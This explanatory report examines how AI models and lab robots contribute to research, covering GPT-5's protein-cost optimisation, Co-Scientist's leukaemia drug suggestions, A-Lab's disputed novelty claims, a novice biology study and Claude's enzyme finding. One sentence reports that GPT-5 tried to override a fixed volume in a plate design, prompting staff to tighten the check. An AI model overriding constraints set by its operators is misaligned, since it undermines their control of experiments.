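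People can also spend less time supervising a system as they grow used to it. At Providence, a US health system, AI scribes did not immediately reduce the time clinicians spent on notes after hours, but that time later fell, according to AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence's ambient AI*. The researchers suggest that clinicians at first stayed late to check the drafts, then needed less time to do so. If the drafts were accurate, this is a real productivity gain. But the clinicians may also have become less careful, which would look the same in the time records. Providence would have to compare the errors left in early and late notes to find out whether they had.

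## What does research gain from combining AI, laboratories and scientists?

AI models and laboratory robots let scientists test far more options than they could by hand. People still choose what to look for, keep the equipment working and decide what the results mean. The clearest gains so far are in narrow tasks with quick, measurable results, such as making a protein more cheaply. It is much less clear whether AI chooses better experiments than an expert would.

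### How an automated laboratory works

In May 2026, researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University described PoLARIS, a laboratory that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026). The scientists chose the ingredients and the property to improve. PoLARIS then repeated a loop about every six minutes:

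1. An algorithm proposes a recipe, including the amounts, temperature and reaction time.
2. Machines carry it out. In other laboratories, technicians may do this.
3. Instruments measure the product.
4. The algorithm uses the result to choose the next recipe.

In some newer laboratories, a general-purpose language model proposes the experiments. Scientists can describe their goal to it in words, and it can draw on published research. Both kinds of loop need people at several points.

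| Where people enter | What they decide or correct | What can go wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Which property to improve, and at what cost to others | The material gets brighter but falls apart in a week |
| Safety | Which chemicals and conditions are acceptable | The robot mixes chemicals that react violently |
| Faulty equipment | Whether the pumps, sensors and ingredients are in order | The model learns from false measurements |
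| Odd results | Whether a surprise is a fault or a finding | The model pursues an effect that came from a dirty sensor |
| Interpretation | What the product is and whether it is new | The laboratory reports a known material as a discovery |

Software can do some of the checking. AutoLabs, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, uses language models to turn a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for a robot. It checks the instructions before sending them, with or without a list of criteria. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the checks without a list were better at catching wrong chemical amounts but could introduce needless steps, such as adding extra water. A person also reviews the instructions before the robot starts. The robot fully carried out two of the five test experiments.

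### GPT-5 and cheaper protein

Cell-free protein synthesis uses a bacterial extract, rather than living cells, to make proteins in a test tube. The mixture also needs DNA that encodes the protein and many salts, sugars and other ingredients, so nobody can try every combination. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for the mixture that produced a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram.

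GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, each with four copies of 78 different mixtures. A program rejected designs that broke the rules, for example by using an ingredient that was not in stock. Robots in Boston then filled the plates, usually incubated them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the mixtures glowed. The laboratory ran 480 plates in six rounds over six months.

People corrected the process throughout. GPT-5 wrote in its early notes that copies of the same mixture were giving very different yields. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients so the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, although most of the enzymes on its list were not for sale.

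Halfway through, the staff improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, more data from each experiment and a paper describing the best published recipe. Results improved sharply in the next round, but so many things had changed at once that it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

Two of the 480 plates had basic design errors that the automatic check missed. On one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so the robots added only two sugars to each well and the mixtures produced no protein. On the other, it tried to override a fixed volume, and the staff tightened the check afterwards.

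The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the published recipe's $698. It yielded 27% more protein, and the cost per litre of mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,283. Judging from the paper's figures, about five-sixths of that fall came from using less extract and DNA. Ginkgo's staff fixed the amounts of both in the standard protocol they wrote. GPT-5's main contribution was therefore to find mixtures that made more protein from those smaller amounts, with an unknown amount of help from the staff's better materials.

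The $698 baseline comes from another team's measurements in its own laboratory. A fairer comparison would test both recipes side by side with the same extract. The companies also do not report a search by a person or a conventional optimisation program on the same robots, so the result shows what GPT-5, the robots and the staff achieved together. When the companies used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six were visible in a standard test, so the recipe may need adjusting for each protein. All the authors work or have worked for the two companies, which paid for the study.

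### Google's Co-Scientist and leukaemia drugs

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for people to test. Its AI agents, built on the Gemini model, generate ideas, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rewrite the best ones. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of the five worked against leukaemia cells in laboratory dishes.

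One of the three, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial of patients with this disease who had already had a lot of treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it before other treatments.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of the most sensitive leukaemia cells at a concentration of only 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-leukaemia cells. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough for them would do more harm to the non-leukaemia cells.

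The result of three out of five is hard to judge without a baseline, and the leukaemia tests did not include drugs that specialists had chosen without Co-Scientist or drugs picked at random. The specialists also deserve some of the credit, because they selected the five drugs from a list of 30. Google researchers led the study, and university scientists took part.

In another test, scientists asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis, produced within two days, matched their finding. This is good evidence that it can reach a correct answer that is not yet in the literature. But the scientists had already done a large part of the research by identifying a question worth asking and learning that it had an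 answer.

### How expert review changed the A-Lab's claims

An automated laboratory can also misidentify what it has made. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders from computer predictions. Chemistry World reports that the team claimed 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. To identify each product, software analysed how the powder scattered X-rays, which gives clues about how its atoms are arranged.

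Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, saw serious problems with this analysis and re-examined it with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others. About three months after the original paper appeared, they published *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. In the predicted versions, each kind of atom had its own fixed places in the crystal, whereas in the known versions different kinds of atom share the same places at random. The two can be difficult to tell apart with X-rays.

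The A-Lab team later published an *Author Correction* explaining that by "novel" they had meant new to their prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 products, with the other four inconclusive. They removed one more compound because the training data had included it by mistake. The team accepted the critics' objection about novelty, but not most of their objection about what the A-Lab had made.

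In this case, a manual re-analysis followed, and outside reviewers then checked it. Doing this before publication would have spared the critics much of their work, but manual checks are hard to sustain at a robot's speed. The A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day. If an expert needed an hour to check each X-ray pattern, the checks would occupy two or three people full-time.

### Hands-on skill as a limit

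Without robots, people need practical laboratory skills to carry out experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI advice helps people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants worked without a teacher in a real laboratory, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

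Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI, relative to the rate without it, runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times.

A lack of hands-on skill may be one reason for the low success rates. A written answer can't easily show someone how to keep a sample free of contamination or what healthy cells look like. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them.

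But hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which depends heavily on such skill, yet 68.8% of the group with AI and 55.3% of the other group succeeded. The difference could be due to chance. On another task, the models also gave wrong information that a beginner would struggle to notice. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but people would still need practice in the laboratory.

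Robots can take over some manual skills. According to Global Times' *China achieves ‘AI-made’ quantum heterostructures*, a team led by Shanxi University in China built a robot that stacks sheets of material one or a few atoms thick. A slight slip during stacking can ruin the sample. The robot made about 100 stacks in about 200 hours. The team also attempted 44 transfers involving graphene at a particular angle that can make it a superconductor, which carries electricity without resistance.

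After screening, the team measured 16 finished devices, and nine were superconducting. The reported success rate of 56% leaves out the attempts that never reached this test. Across all 44 attempts, the rate would be about 20%, though some of the unmeasured samples might have worked too. The article gives no success rate for skilled people doing the same job. The robot is a specialised machine that follows a preset plan, so its success provides little evidence about whether a general-purpose robot could learn many laboratory skills.

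### Who supplied the context for the enzyme discovery?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. The company says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave only high-level direction, asking for interesting, uncharacterised examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents then searched DNA databases for 21 hours and chose 20 leads from more than 200,000 genes. This would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

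One agent found a gene for the enzyme next to a row of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists made the system in their laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce short RNA molecules, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. Despite that headline, nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Anthropic released the results before other scientists had reviewed them.

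Earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the repeats and a second protein of unknown function, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

Days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work (The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026)). He said the team had studied the system for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three (Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*). The team had not published its findings, and he worried that Anthropic might train later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew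 of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biology team had no access to such records.

Both groups may have found the system independently, because the DNA sequences were public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. An outside auditor could help settle this by checking whether Claude's training data included the Copenhagen team's conversations and whether each step in the agents' records can be traced to public sequences. Without such an audit, outsiders have to weigh Mestre's concern against the company's denial.

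If Claude did draw on the Copenhagen team's work, people supplied the most valuable context by showing where to look, and the 21 hours leave out much of the four years behind the discovery. If it did not, people still built the databases, chose the enzyme family and ran the experiments. Either way, scientists may now hesitate to share unpublished results with a model whose developer runs its own biology laboratory.

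### Do ideas or experiments set the pace?

Developers expect rapid progress. OpenAI argues in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the time it takes to repeat experiments holds back much of life science, and that autonomous laboratories can remove this limit. Smith and colleagues expect these laboratories to increasingly replace traditional laboratory work within a few years. Gottweis and colleagues hope to eventually connect Co-Scientist to laboratory robots. Amodei told the UN Security Council that he expects "profound progress in the near future" against long-standing diseases, and he has not ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment.

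Some scientists object that research already has more ideas than it can test. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University argued this in an August 2026 essay in Science, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. He proposes connecting laboratories so that they learn from each other's results and repeat fewer experiments, while scientists set the goals and interpret the evidence.

Zhiling Zheng, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, says in the university's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (2026) that AI is already powerful at predicting new structures, but that most bench chemists care more about making the materials. His team's AI agents started from about 4,000 possible chemical changes and used computer simulations to find ten promising materials for collecting water. Someone still has to make these materials and test whether they work outside the simulation. Zheng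 and his colleague Christopher Cooper want to train models on recipes for making materials, which are scattered through a century of journals and textbooks.

The objection is a version of Jones and Tonetti's bottleneck argument, and it applies more to some fields than others. Robots can run more experiments side by side, but they can't always make each one finish sooner. A protein mixture that takes 20 hours allows hundreds of rounds a year. An animal study that takes three months allows only four rounds a year, however many robots the laboratory has, and a trial that follows patients for five years produces its main result only at the end.

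Even when experiments are fast, other steps can take up much of the time. Ginkgo's laboratory completed only six rounds in six months, although each mixture usually needed less than a day. The team did get faster, completing the last three rounds in two months. Money is another limit. Smith and colleagues say that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory, so an AI that designs experiments almost for free doesn't make them much cheaper to run.

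Research can still speed up if more of the ideas tested succeed. If one candidate drug in five works, a laboratory needs five tests on average to find one that does. If three in five work, it needs fewer than two, so it would find three times as many working drugs with the same robots and budget. The gain from AI therefore depends heavily on whether its suggestions work more often than those of experts. Researchers could measure this by mixing the two sets of suggestions and testing them without knowing which came from the AI.
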